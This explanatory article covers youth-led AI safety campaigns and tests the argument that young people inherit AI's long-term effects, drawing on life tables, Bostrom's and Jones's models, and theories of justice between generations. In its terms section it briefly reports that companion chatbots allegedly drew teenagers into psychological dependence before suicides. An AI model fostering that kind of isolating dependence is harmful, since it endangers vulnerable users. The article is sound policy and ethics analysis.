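# Youth activism on AI safety and the argument that the young inherit AI's effects

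## Who are the young people campaigning on AI, and what do they want?

Youth activism on AI safety is campaigning by school students, university students and recent graduates for rules on how companies build and sell artificial intelligence. It started around 2020, and the best-documented groups are American. Many campaigners make the generational argument that governments should act on AI now because young people will live with its long-term effects the longest and have had the least say in them. Their goals still differ widely, as some want companies to stop offering romantic chatbots to thirteen-year-olds and some want to prevent human extinction.

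A youth-led group is an organisation in which people in their teens or twenties make the decisions. This excludes charities in which adults campaign on behalf of children. Both kinds of organisation work on the same bills, and it is not always easy to tell which is leading the other.

### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model stops counting as frontier once enough better ones exist. The nearest term in European law is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* equates with frontier models.

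Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or damage on a national or global scale, through misuse or because people lose control of it. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to *States take on AI with their own new laws* (2025), a New Republic article. That threshold is fairly low, so a student who fears extinction and a state senator who fears an attack on a power station can both talk about "catastrophic risk" and back the same bill.

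An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Lawrence and Morell (2025), in *Summary of The SAFE CHAT Act*, distinguish companions from multipurpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and cite the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who took his own life after months of attachment to a companion. But in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, which they say drew their son into psychological dependence (*AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, Issues in Science and Technology). A law that covered only purpose-built companion apps might have missed that case.

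Preemption is a US federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. The House of Representatives passed one for AI in May 2025. Lawyers disputed its scope, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes a "moratorium" under which states and cities could have enforced almost no laws regulating AI. Congress removed it from the final bill.

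### The American groups

The best-known youth-led group is Encode, which Sneha Revanur started in California in 2020 at age 15. It now lobbies legislators on frontier AI. In 2024, Encode published an agenda called AI 2030. Its demands ranged from disclosure of AI-generated political ads to independent audits of how fairly AI systems treat people.

Design It For Us worked on social media regulation before it turned to AI. In 2022 hundreds of young activists campaigned for California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law requiring online services to consider children's privacy and safety when designing their products, and in March 2023 a few of them made the campaign a permanent coalition. Its two co-chairs and its team of organising directors are all between 18 and 26. The coalition's *We’re demanding a better online world for everyone* lists 330 members, 18 member organisations, a presence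 in 37 states and a "youth network" of more than 12,000. The membership figure is probably the better guide to how many people do the work. The coalition mobilises for a bill when a supermajority of its members supports it, a stricter rule than many advocacy groups use.

The coalition's first platform, in 2023, dealt with young people's safety online. The Up and Up's *This is an attempt to protect the next generation* describes the founders as trying to bring young people into a conversation about protecting them. The AI platform followed in May 2024, during a presidential campaign in which robocalls had already imitated Joe Biden. The Up and Up's *Youth-led coalition of digital natives launches 'AI Policy Platform' ahead of 2024* sets out its seven principles, the first of which places responsibility for safety on AI companies. Others concern transparency, the companies' business model,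 a "meaningful seat at the table" for young people, and keeping AI from replacing human skills. The coalition also wanted AI in classrooms, with strict limits, and rules that would not block the technology's benefits.

Zamaan Qureshi, then a co-chair, explained the move from social media to AI by saying that largely the same companies dominate both. Qureshi also said that legislators and companies are responsible for spotting faked videos, and that people who grew up online should not be left to do it for themselves. Neha Shukla, another member of the core team, wanted companies to examine risks when they first conceive a product instead of just before they release it.

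None of the seven principles mentions catastrophe or loss of control, but the coalition had signed Encode's AI 2030, and Qureshi called the two documents complementary. By December 2025, Design It For Us counted SB 53, a law about the largest AI developers, among the year's victories, along with a Vermont design code for children and a federal law against AI-generated intimate images. Within three years, the group had gone from campaigning on teenagers' social media feeds to supporting frontier AI regulation. It also became an independent organisation in 2025.

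Two high-school students in North Carolina, Sam Hiner and Mick Tobin, founded the Young People's Alliance, which has since expanded nationally, according to *Howard Opens a Young People’s Alliance Chapter* in The Hilltop, Howard University's student newspaper. In August 2022, the Alliance took on student outreach for another organisation. Its student advocates work at colleges across North Carolina, in state legislatures and in Congress, according to the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which helps to pay for them.

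The Young People's Alliance says on its membership form that its generation's problems are shrinking economic opportunity, the cost of living and the loss of community, and warns that AI could speed up all of them. The group also campaigns on housing, but it specialises in AI companions. It has filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, against the companion app Replika, and it worked with the consumer group Public Citizen on a model bill about emotionally manipulative AI. The GUARD Act is a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors. Hiner welcomed it in the press release that launched it in the House, the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), saying that companions are "designed to addict and isolate us". The ban would protect people under 18,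 and Hiner is older than that, but "us" fits the group's view that companions threaten community in general and that children are only the most exposed.

That view has an audience on the right. A member of the alliance argued in the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, that companion apps undercut the hard work of building marriages and families. Conservative critics are still suspicious of the alliance. AFA Action's *The Young People's Alliance* questions whether the group is organic youth activism, citing its donors and the progressive causes of two board members.

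The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, a pool of foundation money, supports both the Young People's Alliance and Design It For Us. In 2023 it gave out $2 million in grants of between $25,000 and $200,000, according to InfluenceWatch's *Young People’s Alliance*, which lists the Omidyar Network and the Hewlett Foundation among the donors. The 2026 round gave $1.9 million to 24 groups, which are described in Youth Infusion's *24 Youth Tech Organizations to Watch*. The average was about $79,000 each, enough for perhaps one full-time salary. It is fair to point out that these groups depend on a few foundations, but this doesn't show that the donors choose their positions, and a progressive front would be unlikely to produce an essay defending marriage.

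### Students and protesters

Students at many universities run AI safety groups, most of which are only loosely activist. Two of the earlier American ones, at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, date from 2022. A typical group holds a reading course of several weeks on how advanced AI might escape human control and what researchers or governments could do about it, then steers the keenest members towards research projects and jobs. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, has paid student organisers to do this. The groups mainly want to get more capable people working on the problem. They matter to activism because many students first learn about catastrophic risk in any detail through them.

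The protest group PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, calls for a halt to the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, until governments can regulate it effectively. PauseAI is not youth-led, but students volunteer for it. One of them is Laiba Rehman, whom Ginnia Cheng interviewed for Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* in October 2026. Rehman has paused an astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester in the belief that AI could cause human extinction within two years. As a volunteer, Rehman has handed out leaflets, given public talks and helped to organise an emergency protest after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a similar warning.

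Rehman's timetable fits the generational argument rather badly. If the danger is two years away, the old and the young face it together, though the young stand to lose more years of life.

The protests are small. PauseAI's largest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people of all ages. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts that turnout with the more than 1,800 people in one small Pennsylvania town who signed a petition against a proposed data centre and stopped it. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because signing a petition takes far less effort than going to a march, but the gap is wide enough to remain after some adjustment for that.

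The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, is older than any of these groups. It seeks a treaty on weapons that can select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Adults run it, and its youth network involves students and young activists in lobbying governments. Their targets are defence ministries, while the other groups mostly target technology companies. The campaign also began before the chatbots that drew most young campaigners to the subject.

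### Outside the United States

Elsewhere the typical arrangement is different. An established institution brings young people together, and they produce a manifesto or a set of proposals.

Members of the Youth Voice Forum at the EY Foundation, a British charity that helps young people into work, wrote *Don't Build AI Without Us*. Their chief worry is exclusion. They argue that a product which works only for people with money, confidence, digital skills or professional contacts "reinforces the very barriers it claims to solve", and they ask for affordable tools, clear guidance and training. Their complaint that AI doesn't reach enough of the people who could use it is nearly the opposite of the one made by the American campaign against AI companions, which objects to too much of the wrong kind of AI.

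SAYS's *Youths Present Bold Policy Ideas To Malaysian Government* reports that young Malaysians on a fellowship called Youths IRL took policy ideas to their government and called for stronger safeguards on AI. Their mentor, the physician Sean Thum, said that the fellows did the hard work and that Thum helped them with the language of policy. Thum is also an aide to the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, which gave the fellows unusually good access and presumably some sense of what the ministry would welcome. In Canada, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy has taken a more formal approach, using youth assemblies on AI chatbots.

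Other efforts are international. Students working through the Talloires Network, an association of universities, used interviews from around the world to draft a declaration on responsible AI in higher education. Talloires Network's *Designing Everything That Comes Next* acknowledges that they found the interviews hard to condense. Youth for Privacy, a youth-led organisation, sent a representative to an international workshop on children's voices in AI design, where a 17-year-old from Hong Kong spoke for a foundation concerned with digital access. Digital Watch's *Elevating Children’s Voices in AI Design* notes that the Lego Group sponsored the event. Innovation for Everyone, which teaches AI ethics, says it has reached 70,000 students in 35 countries, though that figure counts people taught rather than activists.

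Most of these young people take part at the invitation of an institution. That institution determines whether they can change a decision or are there only for appearance's sake, which is usually called tokenism. Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance can at least choose their own targets.

### Three aims that people run together

"Protecting young people from AI" covers at least three causes, with different victims and remedies, though campaigners and reporters often speak of it as one.

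One aim is to protect minors from harm that AI products are already causing them, through design rules, age limits or bans. The case rests on adolescents' immaturity. The American Psychological Association warned in 2025 that adolescents are less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent of what a bot tells them, a finding that the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee cites in support of the GUARD Act. Most of the leaders described above are now too old for these protections, so they campaign for them from recent memory and on behalf of somewhat younger people.

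Another aim is to secure young people's prospects for work. The people at risk are adults, or nearly so, looking for a first job as companies learn to do without junior staff. About 35% of graduates in a British survey that Huck cites thought AI threatened their career prospects. The Young People's Alliance's *Website Donation Form* warns of a "threat to the future of work", and Design It For Us had a principle on human skills. But the groups' proposals on work are less developed than their concerns. The alliance's best-developed policy work is on AI companions, and restricting minors' access to chatbots doesn't help young adults find jobs.

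The third aim is to prevent catastrophe. Everyone is a potential victim, and the proposed remedies would have developers run safety tests, undergo outside audits or halt development. This aim concerns the young in particular only through the argument that they will inherit AI's effects. The site *Bridging AI policy and youth concerns* makes that argument by comparing AI to climate change. In its account, the NASA scientist James Hansen warned Congress about global warming, but older people did not act and the young inherited the result.

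A single law can rarely serve all three aims. The GUARD Act would not regulate the training of frontier models, and SB 53's threshold of 50 serious injuries excludes harm to one isolated teenager. The aims also attract different allies. Lawrence and Morell, who want safeguards against companion chatbots, work at a conservative think tank concerned with ethics and family life. Someone can share their alarm about these chatbots and still think talk of extinction is absurd.

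Campaigners for all three do share the demand that young people help write the rules. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives*, a group of academics and a high-school student complain that teenagers are missing from nearly every high-level discussion they have seen, even as legislators in at least 27 states introduced bills on chatbots. Including young people would not settle what the rules should say, since a sixteen-year-old might well argue against a ban.

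### The October 2026 platform

The newest platform comes from a youth-led group covered in *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026), an exclusive for the news site Semafor. The group has four top goals: prevent catastrophic risk, allow states to pass their own laws, protect people against digital fakes, and focus on design that helps and protects people. These goals extend beyond the young users in the headline, since the first concerns everyone.

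The goals on fakes and on design continue the older work on online safety. Design It For Us had worried about fakes mainly as a danger to elections, while Revanur spoke of high-school girls whose classmates or strangers had made fake images of them. None of the four goals is about jobs, which is striking given how often young people raise the subject.

Keeping states free to regulate AI is a means to the other three goals, and campaigners pursue it because Congress has done so little. In a letter reproduced in Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, a young New Yorker named Samara G. objected to the proposed moratorium on state AI laws because no federal law protected children from AI companions, so a ban on state laws would leave nothing in their place. Encode's *New open letter raises the pressure on OpenAI to answer key questions* includes a statement against the same moratorium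 and a defence of New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI. The Young People's Alliance asked its supporters to phone Congress about the moratorium.

Preemption remained a threat after that bill. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) explains that two attempts at it had failed in Congress by the time the White House issued a framework for a national standard in March 2026, which would again override state rules. Groups with different aims can easily unite against a broad version, since it would override state laws on both AI companions and frontier models. They would find it harder to stay united against a narrower version that spared child-safety laws, because the groups that care most about young users could accept it and those that care most about catastrophe could not.

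## What exactly does the generational argument claim?

In 2023 Sneha Revanur, then 18, told TIME that it is "our generation that's going to inherit the impacts of the technology" that developers are racing to build. In a TIME essay a year later, Revanur objected that a few powerful men in Silicon Valley were writing everyone's future "without the rest of us having a say". *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) claimed that the young have "the greatest stake in what happens next" and urged governments to act before 2030.

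These are slogans more than a worked-out argument, but it isn't hard to assemble one from them:

1. AI's effects will last for decades.
2. People who are young now will live with those effects for longer than older people will.
3. The young have had the least say in how companies build AI and how governments regulate it.
4. Early choices about AI are hard to reverse.
5. It is unfair to load lasting effects onto people who had little say in them.
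6. So governments should regulate AI now.

Premises 1 to 4 are factual. Premise 5 is moral, and campaigners usually leave it unstated, but without it the other premises only describe who will still be alive. The conclusion also depends on the factual assumption that rules written now would do more good than harm. Someone could accept all five premises and still expect early rules to be so badly designed that they make things worse.

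Premise 2 seems to follow from premise 1 by simple arithmetic, and it covers benefits as well as harms, as the campaigners know. Revanur and colleagues write that young people have "the most to gain — and the most to lose", and Revanur's essay hopes that AI will help to cure disease and end poverty. A longer life with AI gives someone a bigger stake in how it turns out, but it doesn't follow that they should want it to arrive more slowly.

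Premise 3 is true of children, who can't vote. It is weaker for the people who most often make the argument. *AI 2030* had five authors, each aged 19 or 22, and a 22-year-old American has the same vote as a 75-year-old. Young adults do lack seniority, since they rarely sit in legislatures or on company boards. But most pensioners don't sit on them either, and Revanur's complaint about "the rest of us" applies to them too.

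The case for premise 4 is stronger for some choices than for others. An 18-year-old made it well in Common Sense Media's *Congress Risks Failing the Next Generation on AI* (2025), an essay against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws: "A decade is an entire childhood." Congress could have repealed the moratorium after three years, but a child who was eight when it passed would not have got those years back. Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm. Many other decisions are fairly easy to undo, such as a state's age limit, which can be raised, or a company's chatbot, which can be withdrawn.

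### The lesson from social media

Revanur argues for acting early because of what happened with social media. Revanur told TIME that lawmakers took "decades" to act, even after the effects on young people "had been well documented". The essay for Common Sense Media makes the milder claim that Congress is "years behind" on social media.

The milder claim is easier to defend. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and California passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code 16 years later, in 2022. Much of the research on social media and teenagers' mental health dates from the second half of that period, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the platforms caused. So the delay between reasonable evidence and legislation was several years rather than decades, which is still bad.

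Lawmakers sometimes acted before harm occurred. In 1998, before today's big platforms existed, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which limits the data that websites may collect from children under 13. The law shows that early legislation is possible, but many services responded by setting a minimum age of 13, and many children lied about their age.

Legislators have also moved faster on AI. Many states had chatbot bills within about four years of ChatGPT's release, though introducing a bill is far from passing it.

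The comparison with social media is least informative about catastrophic risk, where campaigners most need it. Waiting for documented harm is a poor policy when the harm might kill everyone, since that could not be reversed. Social media does not illustrate this irreversibility well, because legislators could still study and regulate the platforms sixteen years on.

### Years of life at stake

Life expectancy gives rough numbers for premise 2, at least for a catastrophe that kills people. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) reports that the average American aged 20 has 59.7 years left and the average American aged 75 has 12.5.

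Suppose that a safety rule cuts the chance of a fatal catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected gain for each person is:

years saved = cut in risk × chance of being alive at the time × average years left at that time

If the catastrophe would happen immediately, the 20-year-old gains 0.01 × 59.7, or about 0.6 years, and the 75-year-old gains 0.01 × 12.5, or 0.125 years. The younger person gains nearly five times as much. The ratio grows if the catastrophe would happen later, because the older person is less likely to still be alive then.

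| When the catastrophe would strike | Chance that the 75-year-old is alive | Gain for the 20-year-old | Gain for the 75-year-old | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 218 days | 46 days | 4.8 |
| In 2 years | 94% | 211 days | 39 days | 5.5 |
| In 5 years | 84% | 200 days | 29 days | 7 |
| In 10 years | 62% | 182 days | 15 days | 12 |
| In 20 years | 14% | 146 days | 2 days | 88 |

So far this is good for the generational argument. Both people want the rule, and the younger one has more reason to want it.

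The picture changes if the rule also delays something that older people need. Suppose that AI would lead to treatments that add 20 years to the life of anyone who is still alive when they arrive, and that the rule holds them up by five years. About 15.8% of 75-year-olds die before they reach 80, against 0.4% of 20-year-olds who die before 25. When the remaining risk of catastrophe is small, the net effect on each person is roughly:

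net change = c × (L + B) − q × B

Here *c* is the cut in risk, *L* is the person's remaining years without the treatments, *B* is the number of years the treatments add, and *q* is the chance of dying during the delay. The 20-year-old has a net gain of about 0.7 years, while the 75-year-old loses about 2.8 years.

By the same formula, the delay is worthwhile for the 20-year-old if it cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, but the 75-year-old would need a cut of nearly ten points. They could therefore agree completely about the dangers of AI and still want different policies.

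How far this holds depends on how much life the treatments add. If they added less than about ten months, the 75-year-old would also favour the five-year delay. Most of what youth-led groups ask for, such as outside audits or limits on AI companions, also seems unlikely to delay medicine by anywhere near five years. The objection applies much more strongly to PauseAI, which wants development to stop.

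The arithmetic has other limits. These life tables apply 2024 death rates to a person's whole future, so they understate the remaining years of the young if ordinary medicine keeps improving. Life expectancy also varies widely around the average for each age. In the United States, a 20-year-old Asian woman can expect 68 more years and a 20-year-old Black man 53. Discounting future years by 3% annually, as economists often do, shrinks the gap between the ages from nearly fivefold to less than threefold. Counting lives instead of years eliminates the gap for an immediate catastrophe, because each person loses one life.

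### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk an academic subject, examines this trade-off more fully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be best for people now alive. He deliberately sets aside people who don't yet exist.

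It begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. A successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years.

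With a prize that large, age hardly affects the limit, which is about 96% for a 20-year-old and 99% for a 75-year-old, based on the life-table figures. If success added only 20 years, the limits would be about 25% and 62%, so the young and the old would disagree substantially.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom's timing model is more useful. In it, safety work steadily reduces the risk while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best launch date is:

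t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

In this formula, *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, *m₀* is the yearly death rate before launch, and *m₁* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best launch date is now.

If the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for someone with Bostrom's average of 40 years left is about eight months. It is about four years for a 20-year-old with 59.7 years left, and a 75-year-old with 12.5 years left should not wait at all. These figures understate the disagreement between them, because the formula assumes a constant death rate and hardly anyone dies at 20. If the death rate instead rises with age, as it does in life tables, the 20-year-old's best wait is about 23 years,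 while the 75-year-old would still launch almost immediately.

Bostrom also concludes that, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, while the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting. This confirms that young people have a selfish reason for caution, but it also means that a long pause would protect them partly at the expense of older people. *AI 2030* calls for spending on precision medicine but doesn't discuss how its other demands might affect when a cure arrives.

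Two things could soften the conflict. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom replies that grandchildren also love their grandmothers, and he guesses that the two roughly cancel out. Life beyond about 70 might also add little if a person has already had a full life, which would favour waiting. Bostrom rejects this argument because he thinks people dislike extreme old age mostly for its illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

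A footnote in the paper raises a more troubling problem for the young. If the people who control the launch always belong to an age group that does best by waiting decades, then once those decades have passed, a new group of the same age will be in control and have its own reasons to wait. Today's 20-year-olds would be in their forties or fifties by then, and might be less willing to wait than the next generation.

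On the LessWrong forum's page for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic expected people to quote the paper's calculations as a case for acceleration, although these leave out almost every moral and practical problem. The reply defended the paper's standpoint as a possible component of a more complex view, without arguing that it is the correct one. That defence seems fair but limited. Bostrom also says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. Still, readers will probably remember these caveats less well than the paper's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment.

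### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about money. In his simple model, AI raises living standards by 10% for each year that society uses it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption, or some $250,000 compared with the roughly $40,000 a person consumes each year.

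How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. If the value falls slowly (economists call this case log utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it falls somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, after taking a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not run the AI at all in either case. Jones made up the risk figures for illustration, so the finding is how much the answer changes with the assumptions.

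This model doesn't include people's ages, but its reasoning can be applied to them. The length of the future multiplies both the loss from extinction and the gain from growth, so it cancels out. Likewise, a person with 60 years left would lose more in a catastrophe than a person with 12, but would also enjoy the extra wealth for longer. On these assumptions, the young have no more reason for caution than the old. The generational argument tends to leave out this longer benefit, which is a serious gap.

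Jones finds an exception for AI that reduces mortality, which can justify much larger risks. Extra wealth matters less and less to people who already have a lot, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. Age matters here because older people need the treatments sooner. Together, Jones and Bostrom suggest that young and old have little reason to disagree if AI mainly makes people richer, but much more if it makes them live longer.

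### Costs that already differ by age

The generational argument is mostly about the future, but there is some evidence that AI already harms young people more than older people. The evidence comes from a study of American payrolls that first appeared in August 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends that study to June 2026.

They used records from ADP, a payroll company, and followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much a language model could do or speed up their tasks. Then they compared employment by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

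Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the exposed jobs grew by about 10% among people aged 35 to 49.

Firms mostly reduced their number of young workers by hiring fewer, not by dismissing more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI replaces graduates' textbook knowledge more easily than the know-how that comes with experience.

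Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method, which adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Comparing those figures with 19% makes the rise look steeper than it is. By the current measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

AI may not be the cause, and the authors say they have not shown that it is. Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, but controlling for them barely changes the estimate, and excluding technology firms changes it little. Remote work explains only a little in these data, although other researchers found that it explains much more in different data.

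Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. That could mean that something else went wrong for graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or that AI is hurting them because it is good at what they learned.

Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and started to decline before ChatGPT came out. The authors estimate that about 13 points of the 30-point fall from the peak reversed the boom, and the other 17 took these jobs below where they were before it.

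The biggest doubt is whether the pattern holds for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large national survey, which is small enough to be chance. The two sources do agree closely on professional, information and financial services. Young people seem to be finding it harder to get into some white-collar jobs, and AI is probably part of the reason, but how large a part is very uncertain.

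This supports premise 2, but in an unexpected way. These workers are losing out because they are starting their careers, not because they have longer left to live. A 50-year-old changing careers might have the same trouble. The finding also fits badly with one of the remedies in *AI 2030*, a global retraining fund, since the difficulty is in getting a first job.

### If advanced AI comes soon

The generational argument is weaker the sooner the danger is expected. If AI that could cause a catastrophe is five years away, about 93% of Americans who are now 65 will be alive when it arrives, and so will 84% of those who are 75. Most older voters would then bear the effects too, which is a problem for Laiba Rehman's two-year timetable. A campaigner who believes in short forecasts hardly needs the generational argument and could simply tell pensioners that they are also at risk.

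Some older people also see the race to superintelligence as a threat to their own lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, thinks it could keep him from reaching 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and counts Bostrom's paper as part of that case. Bostrom's reasoning implies that a man of 58 should be more impatient for superintelligence than a student if the two agree about the risk. A person who thinks catastrophe is likely will want to wait at almost any age.

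Short forecasts do strengthen premise 3 for children. If advanced AI arrives in five years, a child who is 12 today will not have voted before then. Long forecasts weaken premise 3, though they also put far more of the burden on the young. If advanced AI is 30 years off, few of today's 75-year-olds will see it. But today's 20-year-olds will be 50 and running ministries and companies, so it will be hard to say that they had no part in the decision. They could complain only if choices made in the 2020s had already left them unable to change course, so the argument would depend mostly on premise 4.

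## Do theories of justice between generations support the argument?

In debates about fairness between generations, "generation" can mean an age group, a birth cohort, or future generations (people not yet born). An age group is everyone at a certain stage of life, such as childhood, and a birth cohort is everyone born in a certain period. People move through age groups as they get older but stay in the same cohort for life. Gosseries (2024), in *What is Intergenerational Justice?*, points out that most disputes about generations raise questions about both age groups and cohorts.

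Campaigners on AI make claims on behalf of birth cohorts, age groups and people not yet born. Revanur's claim that "our generation" will inherit the technology is about a birth cohort. The complaint that a ten-year moratorium lasts "an entire childhood" is about an age group, because it would apply to children of any period. Anyone who appeals to "future generations" is speaking for people not yet born.

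Most theory about justice between generations concerns the unborn, so it supports youth campaigners less directly than they might expect. Unlike the unborn, living young people can complain and will soon vote if they don't already. They can also suffer harm in the ordinary way, whereas philosophers dispute whether anyone can harm the unborn at all.

### Jefferson on binding the living

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued to James Madison that one generation has no right to bind another. The earth, he wrote in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use and enjoy it but not use it up. If a man could charge his debts to his land forever, he could consume several generations' worth of its produce, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same was true of a nation.

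He calculated how long a nation's promises could last. According to the French mortality tables he used, half the adults alive at any moment would die within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years, after which most of the people who had agreed to a debt would be dead. He applied the same limit to laws and constitutions, and called enforcing them any longer "an act of force and not of right". With today's American death rates, the same calculation gives roughly 30 years.

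Jefferson's rule would put an expiry date on every AI law, including the ones campaigners want. It would not have stopped Congress from passing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which was within the limit. But Jefferson also considered the objection that later people can repeal a law they dislike. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation make repeal much harder than letting a law lapse. His answer helps the campaigners, since the companies that gained from the moratorium would have lobbied to keep it, and it might well have survived even though Congress could have lifted it early.

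The letter is less helpful about technology itself. A law can lapse after 19 years, but nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Jefferson's ban on using up the land suggests that the living shouldn't do things their successors can't undo. Yet he also wrote that they may manage the earth as they please while they live on it, and he doesn't say which idea should take priority.

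Madison raises a good objection in his reply, which *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes. The living inherit the earth along with everything the dead built on it, and those improvements "form a charge against the living who take the benefit of them". A government could therefore borrow to pay for AI safety research and fairly leave part of the bill to today's primary school children. This challenges the generational argument's unstated premise that it is unfair to impose lasting effects on people who had little say. Every generation does that to the next, and the next often benefits. The premise is more plausible if it covers only serious harms.

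### Rawls on what to leave behind

The American philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know who in it they would be. For duties between generations, he supposed that they also didn't know when they lived, whether in a poor early period or a rich late one. They then had to decide how much each generation should save for the next, with savings including knowledge and skills as well as factories.

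The parties in Rawls's original position have no obvious reason to agree to save anything, because earlier generations have either already saved for them or not. Rawls at first assumed that the parties care about their descendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, he later dropped this assumption and instead required them to choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

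The resulting just savings principle has two stages. While a society is too poor to sustain just institutions, each generation must save towards them. Once those institutions are secure, people must preserve them and pass on at least the equivalent of what they received, but they don't have to make their descendants ever richer.

This removes one argument for building AI as fast as possible. A wealthy democracy doesn't owe future generations the extra growth, although it may want that growth for other reasons. A poor country could still have a duty to seek growth, and AI might be a good way to get it.

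The principle is much stricter about institutions. An AI system that let a small group rule without anyone's consent would violate it, even if everybody became rich. Human extinction would violate it too. People could apply Rawls's later test by asking what rule they would want the scientists and politicians of 1945 to have followed. Presumably they would want a rule under which those people developed computers and antibiotics but didn't gamble humanity on a new invention. The test doesn't settle how small a risk has to be before it stops counting as a gamble, which is what people disagree about with AI.

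The savings principle also doesn't help a 22-year-old who can't find a first job, because it governs what one generation leaves to the next. Rawls has other principles for people who are alive at the same time, including that people with the same talent and ambition should have the same prospects, whatever class they come from. A campaigner could extend this to year of birth, but would need a further argument to do so.

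### Jonas and the wager on humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) that traditional ethics as a whole was no longer adequate for modern technology. Rules like "Love thy neighbor" concern people alive at the same time and leave the distant future to fate. Jonas thought this was reasonable when human actions had small, local effects, but that the effects of modern technology accumulate, spread across the planet and may be irreversible.

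Jonas proposed a new imperative and worded it in four ways. The positive version is to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The negative version forbids destroying the possibility of such life. Of the other two, one forbids compromising the conditions for humanity to continue indefinitely, and the other requires including humanity's "future wholeness" in what one wills. He meant the imperative for public policy, because one person's private choices rarely have consequences on that scale.

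Jonas went further in his later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*. In passages quoted by *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, he says that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity. He recommends a "heuristics of fear", which means vividly imagining what a technology might do to future people so that the thought affects decisions now. He also argues that people who raise the alarm predict disaster to prevent it, so it would be unjust to mock them afterwards because things turned out well.

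Jonas would demand more of AI developers than Jefferson or Rawls would. He would forbid them to build a system they believed had a real chance of ending humanity, whatever diseases it might cure. He would consider it illegitimate even to make Bostrom's calculation, in which a long enough life expectancy can outweigh a large risk of extinction.

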